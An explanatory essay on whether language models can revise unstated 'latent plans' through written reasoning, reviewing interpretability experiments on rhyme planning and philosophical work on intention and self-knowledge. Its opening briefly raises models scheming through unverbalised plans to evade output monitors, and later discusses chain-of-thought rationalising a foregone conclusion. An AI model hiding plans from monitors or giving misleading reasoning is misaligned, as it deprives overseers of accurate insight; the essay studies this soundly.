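# Whether a language model can revise its own latent plans through explicit reasoning

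## What is a latent plan, and what would it take to revise one by reasoning?

A latent plan is a language model's internal representation of a word, answer or action it has not yet written, provided that the representation helps to cause both the eventual outcome and the text leading up to it. Language models produce text one small piece at a time, and nothing in that procedure requires them to look ahead, but some seem to settle early on a later word, answer or action and write towards it. Many models now also write out reasoning before they answer, where they may announce a change of mind. Such an announcement may or may not change a plan that the text has not yet expressed, depending on how written reasoning and latent plans connect inside the model. This matters in practice because a model able to plan without putting the plan into words could scheme without alerting whoever monitors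 its output, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. It also matters philosophically, because the ability to correct a plan may be a sign of knowing it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppose that at the line break, before writing *His*, it had already selected *rabbit* as the ending (their experiments on poems provide evidence on whether it had). Suppose also that a user interrupts at the line break and asks it to reconsider the ending. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, then a line ending in *habit*, which also rhymes with *grab it*. The model may have revised its plan, but several other processes could have produced the same words. Telling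 them apart requires knowing what the model computes, where it stores the results, and which later computations can access them.

### How a model computes and stores its text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. The usual account of how the layers work together comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Each layer reads from this total and adds its own result to it. That result stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model uses the total to compute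 a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes attention as the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another. The rest of a layer processes each token separately. For each token, at each layer, the model derives a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the current query, K and V stack the keys and values so far, and d is the dimension of a key. The key acts as a label that later tokens use to find the value, which is the content they receive.

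Later tokens will need the same keys and values, so the software stores them in a cache, which grows by one entry per layer with each new token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". Singh calculates that each token adds about 0.33 megabytes to the cache of Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. The letters of *rabbit* take up only six bytes, so the cache entries for a line break have plenty of room for information besides the line break itself.

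Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) names o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Singh notes that reasoning workloads increase the amount of text a model handles from around a thousand tokens towards a hundred thousand or even a million. The model processes reasoning tokens in the same way as other tokens. They pass through the same layers as the word *carrot* did, leave entries in the same cache, and influence the final line through attention.

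### Why later reasoning can override a plan but not erase it

In models of this kind, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) proves by induction over the layers that later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. At the bottom of the stack, each token's residual stream depends on that token alone. If the streams up to position *i* at some layer depend only on the tokens up to *i*, then so do the keys and values computed from them. Position *i* reads only from these, so its stream at the next layer also depends only on the tokens up to *i*. This is not a result of storing the keys and values. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *information flow in transformers* that discarding the cache after every token and recomputing it from the whole text would give the same result with more computation.

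So once the model has moved past the line break, it can no longer change the *rabbit* it computed there. A higher layer could have cancelled it while the model was still processing the line break. At later tokens, the model can only give the old entry little weight in attention, or compute a rival such as *habit* and use that to write the line. The original plan is then overridden but still stored at the line break, and any later token that attends to that position may still pick it up.

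The order of the layers adds a restriction, because each layer reads only what the same layer stored at earlier tokens. A result that took most of the stack to compute is therefore available to later tokens only in the late layers, when few layers remain to work on it (see *information flow in transformers*). If the model first represents *rabbit* two-thirds of the way up the stack, the layers below that point cannot read it at later tokens. If the model writes the word down, the token enters at the bottom of the stack and every layer can work with it. A chain of thought that mentions *rabbit* as the likely ending thus lets the model process its plan again from the first layer, provided that some mechanism carried the word from the plan into the text.

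The rule does not hold for models with bidirectional attention, such as diffusion language models, which start from placeholders and fill them in. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes that in these models each new token changes the keys and values at all positions. Software can also interfere from outside, though the model is not then revising a plan by reasoning. Singh surveys methods that discard cached entries to save memory, and a user who deletes part of the conversation forces the model to recompute the rest.

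### Finding a plan and interfering with it

Hanna and Ameisen define a latent plan as a representation that causes the model both to produce a particular word or concept later and to write a context that suits it. They use a sentence about the capital of Texas to show how a representation can meet the first condition without the second. A model may represent *Austin* as soon as it reaches *Texas*, and that representation may well cause *Austin* to appear. But the word in between is *is*, which the model can predict without knowing the capital, so the representation need not have shaped the context. A representation of *accountant* that makes the model write *an* where it would otherwise write *a* meets both conditions. So would a representation of *rabbit* that makes the model write *starving* before it.

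A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues use logistic regression to predict whether a model will call an outside tool: ŷ = σ(wᵀx), where x is the activation vector at one layer and token, w is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. If a probe can read *rabbit* at the line break, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. Ma and Rui (2026) argue in *Where's the Plan?* that if the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word just before it, it will carry information about the rhyme even if no later computation reads it out. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning. Likewise, an encoded decision, meaning an answer or action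 that a probe can read before the reasoning begins, counts as a latent plan only when an intervention shows that it causes the outcome.

Steering is one such intervention. The experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to push the model towards a concept, answer or action:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token, v is the direction, and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α suppressing what a positive one injects. To obtain v, Esakkiraja and colleagues average the activations from examples where the model made one choice, do the same for the other choice, and subtract. The model's parameters stay fixed, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) specifies in its definition, and only its activations change. It also matters which tokens are steered. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one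 established method that adds the vector at a single token position and another that adds it at every position during generation. Steering once, at the line break, introduces something like a plan and leaves the later reasoning unsteered. Continuous steering repeats the push throughout the reasoning and the line, so a model that keeps choosing *rabbit* may have failed to overcome the steering rather than failed to revise a plan. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, in which the model is steered only while it fills its cache for an earlier turn and is questioned after the steering is switched off. Anything it then detects must come from the cached states.

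Ablation removes a component or direction from a model's computation, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what depended on it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses ablation to test for planning. It counts an internal direction as a plan for a future token only if the direction encodes that token and subtracting it changes both the next token and at least one of the others on the way. If *rabbit* is removed at the line break, the line should lose its last word and some of the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui use a related method, activation patching, which swaps in the state from a run on a poem with a different rhyme. All these interventions can go back and alter the state at the line break, which the model's own reasoning cannot do. A successful ablation therefore shows that the plan matters, but not whether reasoning could change it.

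### Four steps that "revising a plan" runs together

For a model to revise a plan by reasoning, it must first form the plan. Later computation must then detect the plan, meaning that it responds to the plan itself and not only to the text so far. The reasoning must reject or replace the plan, and the later output must follow the replacement. Saying that the model changed its mind implies that all of these steps happened, but any one of them can fail while the others appear to have worked.

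Formation matters because a model can only revise a plan it has already formed. The model may not have chosen an ending by the line break and may be ready to improvise. When the user asks it to think again, it can still write that it had been leaning towards *rabbit* and now prefers *habit*, because people write such things when they reconsider. The line then ends in *habit*, even though there was no plan to revise.

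A model's reasoning can replace a real plan without detecting it. Suppose that at the line break the model plans to end the next line with *rabbit*. Its reasoning then lists words that rhyme with *grab it*, as it would for any couplet, judges *habit* the least expected, and picks it. If the model had planned *habit* all along, the same reasoning would have produced the same list and the same choice, and nobody would call that a revision.

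Suppose the user bans animals from the poem. The model's state at the line break causes its reasoning to identify *rabbit* as the planned ending. The reasoning also mentions the ban, but concludes that a rabbit in a simile hardly counts as an animal, so the model keeps the word. The model has detected its plan but failed to reject it. Without the ban, keeping *rabbit* might have been sensible, so keeping a plan after examining it is not in itself evidence of a fault.

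The last step fails when the model explicitly chooses *habit* in its reasoning but the choice has no effect on the line. The old entry is still in the cache, and the model writes *hunger* and *starving* and ends with *rabbit* anyway. The revision can also succeed only partly, as in "His hunger was like a starving habit", where the final word has changed but the words before it still lead up to an animal.

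If a model writes that it will change the last word of a line and then doesn't, the text shows the failure. But if it mentions *rabbit*, writes that it will use *habit* instead, and ends the line with *habit*, the text is consistent with three explanations. The model may have fully revised a latent plan to use *rabbit*, it may never have had that plan, or it may have overridden the plan without using any information about it.

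### Editing a draft and defending a choice

Suppose instead that the user lets the model finish the line and only then asks for a better ending. *Rabbit* is now a token in the text, so the model can criticize it by reading the line, as it would a stranger's, without access to whatever state first led to the word. The same may be true of a model that stops itself after "like a starving", since anyone who has read the first line can guess the noun from the words alone.

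A model can also write out reasons for a choice while its latent plan stays the same. It might weigh *habit* against *rabbit* as the last word of a line, find *rabbit* more vivid, and write the line it would have written whatever the reasoning contained. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the general worry as a model "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion", which is usually called rationalisation. A real reconsideration that ends with the original choice can read exactly the same. In that case, though, the choice was still open when the model wrote its reasons, and a good case for *habit* would have produced a line ending in *habit*.

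## Why would being able to correct a plan show that the model knows it?

People can usually say what they are doing, or are about to do, without watching themselves. When an action goes wrong, they can often correct it because they know what they meant to do. If a language model can correct a latent plan through reasoning, that may likewise show that it knows the plan. But a thermostat corrects a room's temperature without knowing anything, so the argument can only work for some kinds of correction. Philosophers developed most of the ideas behind this argument while studying human intention, belief and self-knowledge.

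### Knowing an action without observing it

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. For example, she knows what she is writing when she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If the chalk leaves no mark, she needs to correct the writing, not her idea of what to write. She quotes a remark that she credits to Theophrastus: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". Many readers conclude that this knowledge is independent of what actually happens. Özaltun considers that a misreading and argues that Anscombe meant knowledge of what happens. The first reading, which claims less, is enough for a language model because the question is whether it knows its plan, not whether it knows that the plan will succeed.

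Anscombe compares an intention to a shopping list. A man goes round town buying the things on his list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the basket has margarine in it, the man has bought the wrong thing and should exchange it, while the detective should change his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry explains that the shopper's list is a model of practical thought, and the detective's is a model of "speculative" thought, which has to fit what is already there.

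The shopper can correct what he does because he has something to compare it with, while the detective has only the basket. The detective might find the margarine odd if everything else was for a butter cake, but he couldn't tell whether the man had slipped or had wanted margarine. In the same way, a reader who sees "His hunger was like a starving habit" may suspect a slip, because habits don't starve, but can't tell without the plan whether *rabbit* was the planned word.

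The shopper can also change the list itself. Suppose he learns that a guest is allergic to milk and crosses out the butter. He now has a reason to buy something else, though the list contained no mistake. Revising a latent plan is more like this than like exchanging the margarine. Crossing out *butter* still seems to require knowledge, since he has to find it on the list first. But he could also throw the list away unread and write a new one, which would change his shopping without his knowing what he had planned to buy. A model that picks *habit* from a fresh list of rhymes may be doing something similar.

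Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of her own action "the cause of what it understands". Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, explains the phrase with the example of Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé, and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. If someone keeps asking her why, she can give these steps in order. Another cook could make the same movements while making an omelette. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her movements steps towards a soufflé.

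Schwenkler thinks this account needs something more, because Vashti's understanding could organise her movements in this way without influencing any of them. His worry comes from Wittgenstein's image, which Anscombe discusses, of leaves that say "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Even if the leaves predicted every movement correctly, they would not be steering. Schwenkler holds that an agent's thinking must guide her movements, so that the two don't match by accident. He finds support in Thomas Aquinas, who held that knowledge is practical when it aims at producing its object and the knower has the power to produce it.

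A model's written reasoning could be like the leaves' announcements. The model might write "I will end on *rabbit*" and then end the line on *rabbit* because an earlier state caused both. Announcing a different ending needn't change the plan either. Anscombe discusses a man who pumps poisoned water into a house and claims that he was only doing his job. She rejects the idea that he could settle what his intentions are by making a little speech to himself. Likewise, if a model writes "I now choose *habit*", whether its plan has changed depends on how that sentence affects the rest of the computation.

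### The person and her parts

A state can guide a person's behaviour without the person knowing about it. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett separated personal-level explanations, which concern people and their sensations and activities, from sub-personal explanations, which concern brains and events in the nervous system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with the phonological loop, a component of human memory that stores and rehearses speech-like sounds. Psychologists attribute this rehearsing to the loop, not directly to the person.

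Dennett later distinguished three kinds of access to information. One part of a system has computational access to information in another part when it can use that information. Some levels of the visual system, for instance, must have access to changes in the inner ear, although people are not aware of those changes. Public access lets outsiders see information inside a system, as when a programmer has a program print its internal values. The access of personal consciousness is the access people have to some of their own states. A probe gives researchers public access to a model's plan. If ablating the plan changes the line, later parts of the model must have had computational access to it. Neither result shows that the model has anything like a person's access to its own states.

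It is hard to say what would count as the person in a language model. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, suggests drawing a similar line by looking at what a state can do. He uses "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs. For example, native speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but they can't state the rules their judgment relies on. In another example, experimenters show each eye a copy of the same random pattern of dots. People see no depth when the copies are identical, but if part of one copy is shifted sideways, that part seems to float in front of the rest or behind it. The brain must measure the difference between the two images, but people only notice the depth.

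Stich argues that such states lack two marks of belief. People ordinarily have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them when asked. They can also combine a belief with almost any other to reach new conclusions, so Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is mistaken. She will probably conclude that he is mistaken if she also believes that English has the rule, but not if her brain merely uses the rule to process sentences. The stored rule contributes to her judgments about grammar, but she can't use it in most of her other reasoning.

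A plan for *rabbit* could be cut off in this way: it might make the model write *starving* and then *rabbit*, but affect nothing else. The model would be using the plan much as a person uses a belief if, before writing the line, it could also conclude from the plan that the poem will mention an animal, that the last word will have two syllables, and that the line will break a user's ban on mentioning animals. Each of these conclusions draws on different knowledge.

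Stich considers an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who counts even the stimulation of the retina as something the perceiver believes, because the perceiver uses it in inference. By that standard, a model would believe everything that its later layers use, including every plan that affects its output. Stich agrees that inference may involve such states, but denies that this makes them beliefs. He argues that using the word so broadly would only force psychologists to invent a new one for the states that people can report and freely reason with. Similarly, if every plan that affects a language model's output counts as known, researchers still need a name for the plans that the model can reason about.

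In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) calls a similar kind of availability access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Block doesn't treat speech as essential, because he wants to allow that animals without language can have such states. He distinguishes access-consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state. The argument about plans doesn't depend on whether language models have experiences.

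Blindsight shows how information can influence behaviour without being available in this way. People with blindsight have damage to the visual areas of the brain and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when prompted to guess what is there, they are often right. Block repeats an observation by the psychologist Anthony Marcel that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, though Block warns that the example takes some poetic licence. The patient can't use the information on his own initiative. Similarly, a model might name its planned ending when asked, but never use the plan when deciding how to write the line. Information may be more broadly available if it is in the J-space, a small part of a model's activations that encodes concepts the model is ready to put into words.

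Asking about a state can also create a new one. Stich discusses experiments in which the psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a face, one with enlarged pupils. The men regularly found that version more attractive but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the difference if asked directly about the pupils. Stich argues that this question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she already believed. Similarly, a model that answers a question about its planned ending may be working out a likely ending on the spot.

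The two marks of belief don't always go together. A post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who is disposed to judge that a rule of grammar is true, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if the rule is true, but is not disposed to conclude that he is. A model could be in a similar position if it correctly reported *rabbit* as its planned ending and then failed to apply a ban on animal words to it. Accurate reports are therefore not enough to show that a plan is open to reasoning. Revision is a harder test because the model has to use the information.

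### Knowing one's mind by making it up

Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains why reasoning should affect a state that one knows in the ordinary way. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, not into her own mind. She answers the question about her belief by considering the reasons that would justify an answer about the weather, which Moran calls transparency. When she makes up her mind about the rain, she also settles what she believes. Similarly, someone asked what she intends to do this evening may answer by deciding what to do.

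Moran contrasts this with knowing one's own state from evidence. He describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced that she feels betrayed by someone close to her, because her analyst's account is persuasive and fits her behaviour. But when she asks herself whether the person did betray her, she may conclude that they did not. She knows that she has the feeling as another person might know it, from evidence. The feeling did not come from considering the facts, and it does not go away when she considers them.

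On Moran's view, therefore, a conscious attitude differs from an unconscious one in more than being observed. In a passage that Schwenkler quotes, Moran compares sleepwalking, walking without thinking about it, and walking consciously and deliberately. Awareness makes the deliberate walk a different kind of activity. Likewise, a conscious belief relates differently to the rest of a person's mental life. If a model had this kind of relation to its plan for *rabbit*, deciding against *rabbit* would normally be enough to change the plan.

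Josep Corbí thinks Moran separates deliberating from observing oneself too sharply. Corbí (2007) argues that some of the movement Moran describes between the two attitudes takes place within deliberation. In *Self-Knowledge, Deliberation, and the Fruit of Satan* (2016), he argues that deliberation is partly observational. For example, someone deciding whether to forgive a friend may first have to notice that she is still angry. If Corbí is right, a model that observes its plan while reasoning about whether to keep it could still be deliberating.

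Moran also defines transparency only for questions in the present tense. A model that is asked which ending it intends can answer by choosing the best one, and the answer will be right if that choice then determines how the line ends. If a user asks which ending the model intended a moment ago, choosing the best one now only gives a guess. To know the answer, the model needs some connection to the earlier plan.

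### Four conditions

These ideas turn the four steps of revising a plan into a test of knowledge. When a language model corrects a plan in its reasoning, the correction is evidence that it knew the plan if:

1. The plan existed before the text expressed it.
2. The reasoning detects the plan otherwise than by reading the text.
3. The plan changes because of the content of the reasoning.
4. The change reaches what the model then writes or does.

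The requirement that the model detect its plan without reading it off the text comes from Anscombe's point about observation, but practical knowledge may not require this. Schwenkler discusses Donald Davidson's example of a man trying to make a stack of legible carbon copies, who may do so intentionally without knowing whether the bottom copies are legible. Schwenkler accepts that people sometimes have to look to know what they are doing, and argues that their knowledge can still be practical if it helps guide the action. A model that rereads its draft may be guiding its own writing in that sense, but it could correct a stranger's draft in the same way, so the correction is no evidence that it knew its plan. Experiments therefore need to vary the plan while keeping the visible text the same.

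A correction can still show that the model knows its plan if the model writes the plan down and then reads it from the text, provided that the plan caused it to write those words. The model must also use what it detected to make the correction. If it identifies its plan and then picks a new ending without using that information, it may have known the plan, but the correction doesn't show it.

Overriding the plan counts as changing it, since the model can't erase the original from its cache. But the override must depend on the content of the reasoning. If a good argument against *rabbit* and filler of the same length both lead to *habit*, the model may have just needed more tokens.

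### Correction without knowledge

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room falls to 17. It resembles Anscombe's shopper in one way, because the setting stays the same and the room has to change. So having a standard and correcting things to fit it can't be enough for knowledge. A person who notices the cold might also consider the price of gas, an open window, or whether everyone is about to leave. None of these affects the thermostat unless it changes the temperature. The thermostat also has no reasoning whose content could affect what it does, so it fails the test.

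When a bus brakes suddenly, a standing passenger's muscles adjust her balance by reflex before she has had time to think. The adjustment depends on information about her posture and signals from her inner ear, and it affects what her body does next. But she doesn't consider whether to stay upright, and she usually couldn't say which muscles moved. Parts of her nervous system corrected her posture, and she may learn of it only when she notices that she hasn't fallen. If a late layer in a language model cancelled a plan from an earlier layer, that would be the same kind of correction, however sophisticated the computation.

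The content of a thought sometimes changes a state that the thinker knows nothing about. Imagining a slice of lemon can make a person's mouth water even if she doesn't know what her salivary glands were doing beforehand. Writing *habit* in a chain of thought could likewise make a model more likely to write it again, whatever ending it had planned. An experimenter could check for this by having the reasoning mention *habit* and reject it. If the line still ended in *habit*, the mention would be causing that ending rather than the argument.

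A more serious counterexample can meet all four conditions. Suppose developers train a model to keep animals out of children's poems, and the training produces a mechanism that responds only when the model has planned an animal and its reasoning contains a reason to avoid animals. The mechanism detects *rabbit* in the activations at the line break and replaces it with *habit*, and the line changes accordingly. In the same model, finding that *rabbit* has too many syllables, or that the previous poem also ended with it, has no effect. This looks like one of Stich's subdoxastic states, which can lead to only a few conclusions.

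The test therefore has to cover more than one kind of reason. If arguments about meaning, metre, repetition and the user's wishes can all change the plan, and poor arguments don't, a special-purpose mechanism becomes an unlikely explanation. Stich doesn't specify how many inferences would turn an isolated state into a belief, and he describes subdoxastic states as comparatively limited in what they can contribute. A model's access to its plans may also be a matter of degree, with some reasons able to change them and others not.

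Repeated success also matters, because a model might guess its own plan correctly once. If it reliably detects different plans behind the same visible text and revises them for a wide range of reasons, it almost by definition has access in Block's sense, meaning that the plan is available for reasoning and for controlling action. Passing this broader test therefore seems sufficient for knowledge in a functional sense, which implies nothing about experience.

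### Knowledge without correction

Someone with a compulsion to check the front door may go downstairs for the fifth time even though she believes that the door is locked and that checking again is pointless. On Moran's account, she knows her urge as an observer would, because deliberating doesn't change it. But she doesn't need to watch her hand turn the handle to know that she is checking the lock, so Anscombe's description of practical knowledge seems to fit her action even though Moran's description of deliberation doesn't fit the urge behind it. Similarly, a language model could have a plan that it can report and use in other reasoning but can't abandon.

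A person with a weak will still knows what he is doing. A man who decides that he should go home but orders another drink can say why he ordered it. The argument for going home didn't change his intention, but learning that the drink was poisoned would. Similarly, a stronger argument may change a model's plan when a weaker one fails. The model may also have considered the argument and rejected it, for example by concluding that a rabbit in a simile doesn't really count as an animal.

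A typist can realise that her finger is heading for the wrong key but be too late to stop it. Similarly, if the word a language model has planned is the next token, the model can't write any reasoning before producing it. A fair test has to leave enough room before the planned word for the model to reason and for that reasoning to affect what it writes.

Stich allows that people can have beliefs they don't report. A paralysed person can't say what she believes, and someone who wants to deceive a questioner won't, but both would report their beliefs in other circumstances. He also accepts that a psychological mechanism could block access to a belief that people could otherwise report. Similarly, a model that fails to revise a plan may still know the plan, and something else, such as its training, may have kept that knowledge from affecting its reasoning or output.

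Knowing a plan therefore doesn't require being able to revise it. The ability to revise is closer to necessary for the kind of self-knowledge that Moran describes, in which deciding what to do normally settles what one intends. Even there, a single failure to revise is weak evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. It is stronger evidence if the model had enough tokens to reconsider, accepted in its reasoning that the plan was wrong, and could make the same change when the original ending was written out. If many different reasons fail to change the plan under those conditions, the most likely explanation is that the model's reasoning can't access the plan or can't control it. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether the model can use the plan for anything else, such as answering questions about the line before writing it.

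## Which plans have been shown to exist before the text expresses them?

The most detailed evidence of a latent plan comes from the experiment with the couplet about the carrot. Later researchers have adapted that experiment to open-weight models and looked for plans in other kinds of text.

### The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at *rabbit*, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and traced which ones had contributed to the word. A feature is an internal unit that often responds to something people can recognise, such as a particular word or sound, and only a few are active at once. Important contributions came from features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of *grab it* had activated features for two candidate endings,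 *rabbit* and *habit*. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and features for meaning combining just before *rabbit*.

A trace through a stand-in model only suggests how the original works, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the *rabbit* features at the line break, Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the words before the ending had changed too. In the original line, the *rabbit* features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word *like*. The new line didn't need a comparison because hunger can be described directly as a habit.

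The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word it was unlikely to choose. When they injected features for *rabbit* and *green* into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model had rewritten the whole line to make sense with the new word, even though that word broke the rhyme.

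Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the *rabbit* and *habit* features and added *green* at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break, the only place these features were active. The ending may still have been open to change later in the line, because the model could represent its planned word differently at later tokens. The experiments also didn't include written reasoning, which would add new text for the model to attend to.

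Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without one. They also call their case studies a biased sample, because their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

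### Planning forward and planning backward

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions, which they call forward planning and backward planning. A plan meets the first if it causes a later word that isn't simply the next token, and the second if it shapes the words before that later word. In the carrot couplet, the *rabbit* features met both conditions, because they led to the ending and to the comparison before it.

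Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the choice between *a* and *an*. A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with *an accountant*, so it has to anticipate the noun to get the article right. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models at sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose *a*. The 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, but only the 14-billion model reliably chose *an* where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases.

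In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for *accountant* were active at the word *is*, and they activated features that promote *an*. Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose *an* where it was correct. Multiplying them by five on examples that a model had got wrong made *an* much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was *a*. Since *a* is more common, a model can usually get it right without planning.

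Two explanations could account for these results without planning. First, the direction for *accountant* might resemble the direction for *an*, so that boosting one boosts the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the other features, and the effect became much weaker. The plan therefore works largely through intermediate features. Second, the model might treat *an accountant* as a single expression that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen consider this implausible for another of their tasks, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "there is 1" instead of "there are 1". Smaller models could work out the number in this task and still choose the wrong verb, so they didn't use the answer to prepare the sentence.

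Couplets were harder. Given 985 opening lines, the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. It seemed to do so with little preparation. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the need to rhyme had little effect on how it began the next line. Features that activate as a line of verse nears its end then made it attend back to *stayed* and retrieve the sound, and it finished with *laid*.

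Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, so the larger models planned forward. It also changed the words in between, but apparently not in a way that helped produce the new rhyme. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then having the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, whereas backward planning should have made it easier to produce in the altered line.

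The best candidates for backward planning in verse covered only short phrases. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had an active feature for a specific word, such as *night*, before it wrote *in the night*. Steering models with such features as they continued children's stories sometimes made them write the whole phrase, and did so more often in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

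### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model relies on there, using three open model families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better, and in the largest model of each family they also clearly beat probes at the first token of the new line. That token is closer to the rhyming word, so probes there should have done at least as well if they were only picking up nearby information.

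The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. For this they patched the activations at one position between opening lines with different last words, such as *fright* and *fear*. If the model relied on that position for the rhyme, the second line should switch to the other sound. These are the switching rates when they replaced the activations at every layer:

| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
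|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break to produce the rhyme. The others drew directly on the first line's rhyme word while writing the second line. A probe at their line breaks correctly predicted the coming rhyme, but erasing the information it detected there would have made almost no difference to what they wrote.

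In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the model's 62 layers. In the early layers, changing the model's state at the last word strongly affects the rhyme. This effect drops sharply around layer 30, and at about the same point, changing the state at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, units within a layer that each perform attention separately, in layers 28 and 30. Changing any single head had no measurable effect. Changing only the rhyme information that these five heads carried to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the entire state there at the best layer.

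The experiment used five pairs of opening lines and one kind of text. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally uses the state at the line break or responds to it only when someone inserts a different one. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme fairly well when it was blocked from attending to either the last word of the first line or the line break, but not when it was blocked from attending to both. The line break therefore seems able to supply the rhyme without anyone changing its state, though the model does best when it can attend to both positions.

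### Why two studies of rhyme seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models on 20 pairs of rhyme sounds. For each pair, they steered the models from one sound towards the other at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one. Ma and Rui tested models from overlapping families and sizes, but found a planning site at the line break in only one.

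The measurements largely agree. Maar and colleagues' steering worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models, and Ma and Rui's replacements also worked there in most models. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The conclusions differ because Maar and colleagues count a representation at the last word as part of a plan, while Ma and Rui look for a plan that has moved to a separate position.

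The stricter reading has an advantage here. The last word of the first line is already in the text, and any model that rhymes must use its sound. Changing the model's activations at that word from *fright* to *fear* in the lowest layers is close to changing the word in the prompt. Even a model that improvised until the final word of the rhyming line would then rhyme with *fear*. A changed rhyme therefore shows that the model uses the sound, but not that it has chosen an ending.

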